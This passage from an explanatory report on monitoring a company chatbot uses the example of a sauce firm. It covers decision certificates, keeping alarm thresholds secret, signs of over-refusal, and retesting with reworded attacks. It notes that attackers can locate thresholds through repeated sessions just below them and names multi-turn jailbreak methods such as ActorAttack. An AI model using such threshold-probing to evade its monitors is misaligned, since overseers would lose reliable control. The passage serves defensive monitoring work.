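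They also propose a *decision certificate*, a short explanation of each intervention. It names the signals that contributed most and summarises the relevant part of the conversation, but leaves out the thresholds and the exact definitions of the signals. The system builds the certificate from the recorded measurements because a model writing freely could produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the alarm.

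The certificate has to leave out some details because a full explanation would show the driver what to avoid next time. But a vague message about unusual activity is useless to an innocent supervisor, who needs to know what the mistake was to correct it. Mishra and colleagues leave open how much users and operators should each see.

The firm could tell the user which request caused the problem, which rule applies and how to appeal. Reviewers would also see the signals, and only the few people who maintain the monitor would see the thresholds. The explanation would give the supervisor enough to object that she was only checking a faulty report. The driver would learn nothing new, since he already knew he couldn't have the recipe. The thresholds won't stay secret forever, because a patient attacker can learn roughly where they are from the conversations that trigger a response.

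### Signs that the response is failing

Complaints from people with a good reason to ask are the clearest sign of over-refusal. For a public chatbot, these would come from security and medical researchers, and at the sauce firm from payroll, food safety and the kitchen. The firm should count complaints and overturned decisions by department, because a low average can hide one team that can barely use the assistant. It should also watch for falling use, since some people will give up without complaining.

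The answers to the question about purpose are also worth checking. If nearly all staff give an acceptable reason and carry on, the question may only be delaying them. If many give the same reason in the same words, they have probably learned what to type.

Repeated sessions just below the alarm threshold are harder to interpret. They may come from someone testing the limits, or from a new cook who works with the recipe every day. A reviewer should read a few of them before the firm changes anything, because lowering the threshold for everyone would also flag many people who have done nothing wrong.

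The firm should also rerun its attack tests with new wording and at least one new method after every change. If the old attacks now fail but reworded ones succeed, the model or the monitor has learned the phrasing of the test. Testing SafeMTData only with ActorAttack, for example, would have made it look very successful.
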